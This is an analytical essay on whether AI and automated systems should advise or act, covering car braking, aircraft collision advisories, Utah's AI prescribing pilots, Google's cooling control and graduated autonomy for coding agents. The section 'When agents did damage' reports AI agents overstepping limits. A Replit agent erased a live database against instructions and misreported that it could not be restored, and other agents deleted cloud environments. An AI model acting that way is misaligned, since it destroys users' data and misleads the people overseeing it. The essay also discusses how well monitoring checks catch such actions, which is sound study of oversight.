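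Aukema and colleagues did not know how far each car had travelled, so they used crashes in which a car was hit from behind as a measure of how much it was on the road. If cars without the equipment hit another vehicle 1,000 times for every 1,000 times they were hit from behind, and cars with it hit another vehicle 510 times for every 1,000, the estimated reduction is 49%.

This method assumes that automatic braking does not change how often other drivers hit the car from behind, but it might increase these crashes if the car sometimes stops more sharply than those drivers expect. If it made them 10% more common, a true reduction of 44% would look like 49%. Cicchino's study of General Motors cars avoids this problem because it counted crashes per insured vehicle, and its estimate of 43% suggests that any such bias does not explain the whole benefit.

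The latest update, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), covers 98 million vehicles and 16 states. Automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49.1%, and those with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%. It reduced serious or fatal ones by only 41.8%, perhaps because these often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports that the reduction in rear-end crashes rose from 46% for cars from model years 2015–2017 to 52% for those from 2021–2023.

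The update did not estimate the effect of collision warnings alone, because too few newer models had only a warning. The direct comparison between systems that warn and systems that act therefore relies on data from older cars.

Lane-keeping systems offer weaker evidence that acting prevents more crashes than warning. PARTS found that cars that could both warn the driver and steer back into the lane had 5.3% fewer single-vehicle crashes off the road. Cars that only warned the driver had about 2% fewer, which was not a significant reduction. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so steering may add little. PARTS also knew only what equipment each car had when it left the factory, and drivers often switch lane-keeping off.

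### Why warnings worked as well in trucks

Trucks are the main counterexample. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) describes Eric Teoh's analysis of about 2,000 crashes over more than two billion miles driven by heavy trucks from 62 carriers. Trucks with warnings had 44% fewer rear-end crashes than trucks with neither system, and trucks with automatic braking had 41% fewer. For crashes of every kind, the reductions were 22% and 12%.

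Professional drivers may respond better to warnings because they spend their working day on the road and a serious crash could cost them their job. The carriers in the study also used a video-based safety programme, so a driver who ignored a warning might have had to explain it to a manager. Among trucks that still hit another vehicle, speed fell by more than half between the warning or automatic braking and the impact, so many warned drivers evidently braked hard.

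A truck's weight may matter too. Heavy trucks take a long time to stop, so an early warning to an alert driver could help more than automatic braking at the last moment. IIHS itself offered only general explanations, such as differences between drivers or between the systems that carriers bought.

The figures for all crashes suggest that the groups of trucks differed in more than the systems fitted to them. If the systems prevented only rear-end crashes, those crashes would have to make up half of all crashes among trucks with neither system to explain the 22% reduction with warnings, but only 29% to explain the 12% reduction with automatic braking. The two shares should match, because both comparisons use the same trucks with neither system. Chance could explain the mismatch, or carriers may have given the trucks with warnings to better drivers or used them on safer routes. The study is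 a good reason to doubt that automatic braking always beats a warning, but it does not show that the two are equally effective.

### How pilots respond to collision advisories

Large aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and predicts whether any will come too close. It first alerts the crew to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

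On most aircraft, the pilots must then fly the manoeuvre themselves, normally starting within five seconds. This resembles an advisory-only cap, except that pilots are supposed to follow the advice rather than weigh it up. In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The airliner's crew had followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb.

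EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, used a year of radar data to check how well pilots comply with TCAS advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, of which 1,032 could be assessed under a strict method that followed industry guidance. After eight seconds, pilots were following 38% of these 1,032 advisories correctly. In another 34%, they were flying in what the method counted as the opposite direction.

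The second figure is less serious than it sounds, because over 90% of the "opposite" responses were to instructions to level off, and many of those pilots were probably just late. For example, TCAS might tell the crew of an aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute to level off. If the pilot reacts after five seconds and slows the climb at the standard rate, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute three seconds later, so the strict method would count this correct response as opposite.

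Michalski and Drozdowski therefore tried a second method that accounts for reaction time and how quickly an aircraft can change its climb or descent.

| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

The lenient method seems fairer, and IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* recommends that airlines use it. But even by this method, only 85 of 270 responses to instructions to climb or descend count as correct.

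*Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, from the aircraft maker Airbus, gives a higher figure of 58.7% for correct crew reactions and credits EUROCONTROL's April 2021 edition. The 2022 edition did not revise the compliance results, so the date does not explain the difference. Airbus's breakdown (29.8% of responses too weak and 11.5% absent, excessive or opposite) looks much more like the results of the lenient method than those of the strict one. Airline crews also complied better than business, cargo and military crews, so 58.7% may be the lenient result for airlines alone, but Airbus does not explain the calculation.

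The radar study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe, but compliance was also poor at high altitudes, where that explanation is less likely. Lack of practice may contribute, because advisories are rare. The data contained 1,256 first advisories in over nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,200 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every nine years.

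Unnecessary advisories may also weaken pilots' trust. TCAS has no information that an aircraft is about to level off at its assigned altitude, so it can raise an alarm about two aircraft that would have passed a safe 1,000 feet apart. Olszta and Olson, who analysed 36,689 American advisories, report that some aviation organisations want fewer such alerts. A late response to one of these alerts may do no harm, so the compliance rate does not directly measure danger.

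The few close encounters suggest that compliance matters. When TCAS told pilots to descend and they did so correctly, the aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically, compared with 295 feet when the response was too weak. But these averages come from 4 and 12 cases, and Michalski and Drozdowski say their study cannot directly determine the effect on safety. According to FlightGlobal, pilots' and controllers' associations called the trend of non-compliance in the first edition's results alarming.

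### Letting the autopilot respond

Some Airbus aircraft can fly the advisory automatically. The crew can leave the autopilot on and monitor the manoeuvre, or take over at any time, so the system acts under supervision rather than only advising. Across more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, Airbus found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of advisories. Airbus has an interest in this result because it sells the function, but the figure suggests that most pilots will let a machine act when they trust it and can overrule it.

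Mid-air collisions are too rare for anyone to compare accident rates with and without this function, so the evidence on safety comes from simulation. *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, published in 2011 by the European air traffic research programme SESAR, modelled its use on all aircraft with TCAS. The report measured the risk that remains with TCAS as a percentage of the risk without TCAS.

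With realistic manual responses, TCAS left 33.2% of the risk that would exist without it. If every autopilot responded within four seconds and every crew let it, 12.5% would remain.

Most of the gain came from getting more aircraft to respond at all. In the model, about 20% of pilots ignored advisories. If those pilots also prevented the autopilot from responding, 30.9% of the risk remained, only slightly less than with manual flying. More precise manoeuvres therefore accounted for only about 23 of the 207 dangerous encounters that automatic response prevented.

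A slow autopilot could make things worse. With a seven-second delay, and the same pilots still refusing to comply, 38.6% of the risk remained. The delay also slowed the response when TCAS strengthened or reversed its first instruction.

Faster action could also reduce false alarms. TCAS has to warn pilots early because they need time to react. The researchers simulated a version that waited three seconds longer before issuing an advisory, with an autopilot that responded in two seconds. Fewer aircraft received advisories, and the risk was still about 60% lower than with manual responses. But in one simulated encounter, the later advisory sent the aircraft the wrong way, and it passed 50 feet from the other aircraft instead of 1,200.

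### The conditions that favoured action

In cars and aircraft, people had only seconds to respond. A car at 40 miles per hour travels about 27 metres in the second and a half its driver takes to react, so a correct warning can still come too late to help.

The machine's task was also narrow. It had to slow a car or change an aircraft's vertical speed, and the driver or crew decided everything else about the journey. Volvo's early system braked only at speeds up to 19 miles per hour, yet cars with it were in far fewer rear-end crashes.

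Engineers could also test the trigger thoroughly. They can drive a car at a dummy vehicle hundreds of times, and European researchers had been testing TCAS against models of real encounters for over a decade before SESAR ran its simulations. In both fields, engineers soon find out whether a collision was about to happen.

Finally, a false alarm usually did much less harm than the collision the system was meant to prevent. An aircraft might leave its assigned altitude by a few hundred feet, or a car might brake for no reason. These errors are unpleasant and occasionally dangerous, and American regulators have investigated complaints of needless braking in some Honda cars.

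These four conditions occurred together, so the records can't show how much each one mattered. The conditions also don't guarantee that systems that act will do better than systems that warn, since all four apply to trucks, where warnings did just as well. Results also depend on how well the person responds.

### Diagnosis, loans and repairs

AI systems that advise on a diagnosis, a loan or a repair usually meet fewer of these conditions.

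| Condition | Diagnosis | Loan | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only seconds to respond | Rarely | No | Rarely, except in an emergency shutdown |
| Narrow task | For one disease in one type of image, but not for an undiagnosed illness | Fairly narrow | Only for a few well-understood faults |
| Well-tested trigger | Possible if doctors can later confirm the disease | Partly, because nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid | Difficult for rare faults and unusual equipment |
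| Low cost from a false alarm | Low for another test, high for surgery | Often high for a rejected applicant | Low for an inspection, high for replacing equipment in a well |

Urgency is the condition most often missing. A doctor with a day to consider a diagnosis can read the advice, order another test and ask a colleague. Most of the doctor's mistakes will not come from reacting too slowly, so a hospital can learn little about that decision from the large advantage of automatic braking over a warning.

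That does not make it safer to limit diagnostic software to advice. The FDA-authorised eye-screening system meets every condition except urgency, since it does one narrow, well-tested job and a false alarm usually leads only to a specialist visit. Without urgency, the choice depends on the error rates of the software and its reviewers, and car crash data can't be used to estimate those rates in a hospital.

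Experiments on automation bias show people accepting bad advice, but in the aircraft record many pilots failed to follow good advice promptly, even though they were trained to. This part of the record is more relevant to slow decisions, so an organisation that limits a system to advice should check how often and how soon staff act on correct recommendations.

An organisation can also look for urgent, narrow actions to automate within a slower job. Implanted defibrillators detect a dangerous heart rhythm and deliver a shock without a doctor's approval, while a doctor still decides on the patient's other treatment. Banks automatically block suspicious card payments within seconds and let the customer release them later. A wrongly blocked payment is much easier to put right than a wrongly refused mortgage. ExxonMobil's engineers could likewise keep deciding which equipment goes into a well while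 a separate, thoroughly tested system shuts down a pump that is about to fail.

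## Systems given authority in stages

Under graduated autonomy, an organisation decides in stages what a system may do by itself while the system is already in use, whereas carmakers decide whether a car may brake by itself before they sell it. The organisation relies on the record from each stage to justify the next, which only works if the record would show that a system isn't ready.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

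Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules so that companies can test new products. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers four medical pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

Doctronic's program began in January 2026. Its software renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, at $4 per renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps. The patient proves her identity, photographs the label and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The software then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

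Nolla's system issues initial prescriptions, but only for acne and from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review similar to Doctronic's.

| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
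| A physician checks a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

In both pilots, the software starts by acting with approval, so neither includes a period in which it only advises. The number of patients determines when the software moves to the next stage. Doctronic's agreement lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the software, but the review plan sets no score for moving on or for going back a stage. The state can end the agreement at any time.

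Published accounts differ on the details. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says that physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, not the first 250 patients overall. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, which reviewing 250 requests per group might explain. It also describes a looser second stage, in which the company would sample 10% of cases.

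In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

The 97% is probably too high, because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had objected to. The second physician might also have objected to some that the first approved. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the software and both physicians could miss it.

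By these percentages, out of every 1,000 requests, the software recommended 720 renewals, the first physician questioned about 65 of them, and about 22 never received a physician's approval. The software referred the other 280 requests to a physician, who considered about 87 of those referrals overcautious. The state welcomed the caution, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. But doing so would mean that part of the first-stage record no longer applied to the system in use.

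Nonalgorithmic, citing an investigation by the radio station KUER, later reported that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 cases. That is more than 2% of completed renewals if all 13 cases came from that group, but about 0.6% of all requests. Doctronic reported no adverse events, and the state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's data.

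### What 100 or 500 patients can show

Suppose physicians approve all of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions unchanged. By the rule of three, the share they would reject is below 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions approved unchanged, the limit falls to 0.6%, which is still consistent with 600 prescriptions that physicians would reject in the next 100,000. A single rejection would raise the limit to about 4.7% after 100 prescriptions, or 0.95% after 500.

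A hospital or company may be able to stop approving every acne cream prescription in advance after 100 patients. Most mistakes with a cream cause irritated skin or weeks of useless treatment, and the patient can stop using it. At the doctor's rates in the earlier error model, about 90 error-free cases justified delegation if all errors did equal harm. If the machine's errors did ten times as much harm as the reviewer's, the hospital or company would need about 900.

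Doctronic's numbers are larger, but so are the risks. A clean record supports an upper limit on the error rate of 1.2% after 250 patients and 0.24% after 1,250. Nonalgorithmic notes that the drug list includes sacubitril-valsartan, a heart-failure drug that needs blood tests for safe use. If patients were spread evenly over 190 drugs, 1,250 patients would provide fewer than seven cases per drug. It is therefore much better to count patients separately for each group of medicines.

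The limits also assume that the physician recognises every bad prescription. If she would notice only 60% of them, 500 clean cases support a limit of 1% rather than 0.6%. The limit is much higher for small groups of patients. Some acne treatments are unsuitable in pregnancy, and if 2% of patients were pregnant, 500 patients would include only ten pregnant ones. The rule of three is too rough for so few cases, but the exact calculation gives a limit of 26% for that group.

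Neither stage provides much evidence about rare harm. A severe reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing among 500 patients. Reviewing decisions also doesn't show how patients fared, so a physician who finds a prescription sensible in October doesn't learn whether the patient's skin was better in January.

Statistical checking is weakest in the final stage. Doctronic received about 257 requests a month, so a monthly sample of 5–10% would contain at most 13 to 26 cases. If 2% of renewals were wrong, the sample would include none of them in 59% to 77% of months. Sampling would quickly reveal a fault that spoiled a third of renewals, but it could miss a slow decline for a long time.

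### The dispute over human review in Utah

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the renewal pilot's immediate suspension. Its letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, warned that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused. One of its main reasons was that physicians reviewed every renewal in the first stage (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This was a fair answer in April, but it will no longer apply once the pilot moves past that stage.

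*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that five AI specialists oversaw the pilot and that none was a doctor. The state has since formed a joint working group with the licensing board.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that staged pilots replace continuous human review with occasional review. Any form of graduated autonomy eventually does this, so the objection is strongest where the samples people still review are too small to find errors, as they seem to be here.

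The board's comparison with a careful assessment may also make the present system look better than it is. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argues in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that clinicians often approve ordinary renewals with limited individual review. If so, the software's error rate should be compared with that of a busy clinic, but the published results include no such comparison. According to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, after about three months the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefits either.

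Utah appears to have learned about liability from the first pilot. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found that Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, forbids terms that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's outputs. Nolla therefore risks greater liability if it widens the software's authority too soon.

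### Google's data centres

Google's data centres are a longer-running example of one organisation moving from advice to action. In July 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, described a system that recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers. Neural networks trained on years of sensor readings predicted how each setting would affect energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out settings that would breach operating limits. In a live test, the recommendations cut cooling energy by up to 40% and total overhead, meaning energy used for anything except computing, by 15%.

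In August 2018 Google and DeepMind announced that the software now controlled the cooling directly. The operators had prompted the change. They said they had learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. An error model leaves out this effort, since even correct advice can take more staff time than it is worth.

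Every five minutes, the new system takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the effect of many combinations of actions, and chooses the one that should use least energy within the safety limits. Google kept several protections:

- The software discards actions when it is not confident of their effect.
- It checks each chosen action against limits that the operators wrote, and the data centre's own control system checks the action again.
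- Operators can take back control at any time, and simpler fixed rules then run the cooling.

Google also limited the software to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. The savings rose from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later, as the system gathered more data.

The 40% from the advisory period was a peak in one test and the 30% was an average over a different period, so comparing them doesn't establish that acting saved more energy than advising. The change clearly saved the operators effort. Google did not publish how often operators took back control or how often the second check blocked an action, which would have been the most useful evidence on safety.

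DeepMind later tested similar software outside Google, in live experiments with the equipment maker Trane at two commercial sites. Its researchers reported in 2022 that direct control by the software saved about 9% and 13% of energy compared with the existing controls, less than the savings published for Google. By then Jim Gao, who had led the data-centre work, had co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control to industrial plants.

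Cooling is well suited to giving an AI system authority in stages. A building warms slowly enough for staff to intervene, sensors report the result within minutes, and the system makes hundreds of decisions a day. Staff at a clinic that prescribes 257 times a month would learn far more slowly how well a system performs.

### How programmers supervise coding agents

Programmers often choose how much authority to give an AI coding agent, without a regulator or fixed stages. By default, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it edits a file or runs a command that could change something, but users can let it proceed without asking.

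In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and warned that people stop paying close attention when they approve so many. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive. If 20 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a careful programmer might refuse all 20 and another 50 she disliked, while a careless one might refuse 70 harmless prompts and approve every dangerous one. Both would have approved 93%. To measure the share of dangerous requests that users catch, someone would have to plant some among ordinary requests or examine a sample of approvals afterwards.

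Anthropic's February study of Claude Code found that supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each action to watching the work and intervening.

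That is the pattern graduated autonomy aims for, but it could have other explanations. Users who have switched off the prompts can object only by interrupting, so they are likely to interrupt more even if they are no more attentive. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave after ten. The study also did not measure how many harmful actions either group stopped.

On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so it provided some of the checks itself. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People were probably right to intervene less with a better agent. But the longest uninterrupted runs lengthened steadily from October to January, without jumping when a new model came out, so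 the change may partly reflect growing trust as well as growing ability.

Anthropic responded to the 93% figure with a mode in which a second AI model decides whether an action may go ahead. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic recommended using the mode instead of running with no checks, but advised against using it in place of careful human review of critical systems. Nobody has reported how many of the same 52 actions human users would have stopped, so the test can't show whether the checker is better or worse than the prompts it replaces.

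### When agents did damage

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent erased the live database, although he had told it to make no further changes without permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

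An advisory-only cap would probably have prevented this, because Lemkin had forbidden changes and would have had to run the command himself. He might still have run it if the agent had presented it as a routine repair. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate live databases from development ones and add a mode where the agent can only plan and discuss. Separating the databases protects the live data however the agent behaves, and the agent can still write and test code.

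A less clear case occurred in February 2026, when Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move one of his websites to Amazon's cloud. His online course site already ran there, and the two sites shared a setup in Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment from a written description. The agent loaded an old description that covered the course site, then proposed deleting everything it listed as the cleanest way to remove some duplicates. Grigorev wrote afterwards that he didn't stop it because the proposal had looked logical. The command erased two and a half years of students' work, which Amazon's support staff recovered about a day later.

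Limiting the AI to advice might not have changed the outcome here, because Grigorev saw the bad idea and accepted it. It would have given him one more chance to stop, since Terraform normally lists what it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes". He now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself, which partially limits the AI to advice.

Amazon suffered a similar failure. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a cloud service in December 2025, and that Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment the service ran in. The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon said that the event was limited, blamed an engineer who had broader access than intended, and argued that any tool or manual action could have had the same result. Limiting Kiro to advice would have stopped it from carrying out the deletion.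 If Amazon is right about the access, though, an engineer following Kiro's advice could have done the same. Amazon responded by requiring a second person's review for access to live systems.

People also delete databases by mistake. In 2017 a tired engineer at the software company GitLab removed the wrong directory, and the company lost about six hours of customers' data because its backups had failed. Three incidents involving agents therefore don't show that agents delete data more often than people do. Comparing the two would require knowing how many risky operations each performs, and no company has published those figures.

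In all these cases, the person or program had access to live data that the task did not require, or nobody had arranged a reliable way to undo the mistake. Removing that access gives up less than capping the whole agent. A cap is more reasonable for commands that destroy live data, where a few seconds of a programmer's time could save days.

### Rules for promotion and demotion

Most schemes specify in much more detail how a system earns authority than how it loses it. Eide and Holt's proposal for robots is an exception.

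Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, tie each permission to one robot, one kind of task and one site. For a robot that works near people in an institution such as a care home, with a person available but not watching constantly, their example requires:

- at least 400 supervised hours on the task at that site
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of the robot's behaviour
- correct use of the fallback procedure in at least 98% of cases
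- no unresolved near miss or injury

The first two conditions don't fit together well, because 400 hours is too short to confirm a rate of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. At that rate, a robot is allowed only one intervention in 400 hours, but this result is also compatible with a true rate of about 1.2 per 100 hours, nearly five times the target. Even 400 hours without an intervention supports an upper limit of only 0.75 per 100 hours. By the rule of three, the robot would need 1,200 hours without an intervention to show that it met the target. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated their thresholds empirically.

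Their rules for demotion are stricter. A robot that stops meeting the conditions drops one level automatically. A minor injury or near miss suspends its permission, and an injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, ends it. Automatic demotion is valuable because a manager who has already reduced the night staff will be reluctant to take authority away from the robot. But automatic demotion also gives staff a reason not to report near misses, so a care home would need another way to find them.

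Evidence from an institution doesn't count towards use in private homes, and robots that keep learning on site can't be given as much authority as those whose software is frozen. Both rules reflect the problem with Doctronic's possible retuning, which is that a record only shows how a particular system performed in a particular place.

Under proposals for self-driving laboratories, in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, a system would gain authority after hundreds of operations without an incident and return to an earlier stage after an incident. Three hundred operations without an incident are evidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1%. That rate may be acceptable if a failure would only spoil a sample, but not if it could cause an explosion.

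*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety design for such laboratories, therefore adds limits that don't depend on the system's record. Software between the AI and the equipment replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. For example, if a reactor must stay below 150°C, a rule might let its temperature rise each minute by at most a tenth of the remaining gap, which is 4°C at 110°C and 1°C at 140°C. This protects against overheating only if the sensors work and engineers have described the reactor correctly. Google's second check on cooling commands serves the same purpose.

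Clinical proposals contain fewer numbers. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, describe three levels, from raising alerts to making recommendations to limited direct action. They want each level to be granted on evidence but do not say how much is enough. Liu and Liu would require a written case that links each permission to evidence from the setting where the system is used, and would downgrade or suspend the permission when the conditions it depends on no longer hold. A hospital could then suspend the heparin software's authority on the day it changed its blood-testing equipment, instead of waiting for an incident.

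| Scheme | Promotion | Demotion or suspension | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic in Utah | Number of patients | The state may end the agreement | In use; still in its first stage after seven months |
| Google's cooling | Google's judgement, after two years of advice | Operators take over, and fixed rules run the cooling | Used in live data centres |
| Claude Code's automatic mode | The user switches it on | Three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, bring the user back | In use |
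| Eide and Holt's robots | Supervised hours and few interventions | Automatic, by severity | Proposal |
| Self-driving laboratories | Hundreds of clean operations | After an incident | Proposal |
| Liu and Liu's clinical systems | Evidence from the place of use | When supporting conditions fail | Proposal |

The schemes in use have simpler triggers than the proposed ones, and none requires a measured error rate before promotion. Of those covered here, only Claude Code's rule has a numerical trigger for demotion. It works within a single session, so it can interrupt an agent that is misbehaving now but can't detect a slight decline since last month.

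### What staging gains, and the pressure to hurry

Graduated autonomy produces evidence that permanently limiting a system to advice cannot. As long as a physician approves every renewal, nobody learns how the software performs without that approval, or whether pharmacists and patients would notice its mistakes. Staging also lets an organisation use its reviewers' time where it is most useful. Google's operators, for example, no longer had to carry out each change but could still take over.

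Doctronic faces pressure to widen its system's authority in Utah. If a physician costs $120 an hour and spends three minutes on a renewal, the review costs $6 while the patient pays $4, so Doctronic would lose money on every renewal until the first stage ends. The company told Perrone in July that it expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, and it hopes to add more drugs. In the TechTarget article, the Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to a product after approval without the scrutiny the product first received.

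Programmers face a milder version of the same pressure. Each approval prompt takes a few seconds, and the agent may never delete a database. Many people will reasonably switch the prompts off because they find them annoying, but their doing so is not evidence that the agent is safe.

An AI system permanently limited to advice can still gain authority in practice if reviewers stop reading its advice before approving it. A company can cause this without changing the system's formal authority by giving each physician more cases per hour. Granting authority in stages at least makes the increase visible and gives a regulator a chance to refuse it.

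None of these organisations ran capped and staged versions of a system side by side. Google changed from one to the other, Utah's pilots have no advice-only group, and Claude Code's users chose their own settings. Such a comparison is feasible for common errors. Utah could randomly assign half of renewals to be approved by a physician in advance and half to be reviewed afterwards, with independent physicians checking the results of both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 1%, it would need about 2,300 requests in each group, which would take around 18 months at the pilot's pace. To have the same chance of detecting a difference in serious harm between two patients in 10,000 and one in 10,000, it would need more than 230,000 requests in each group.
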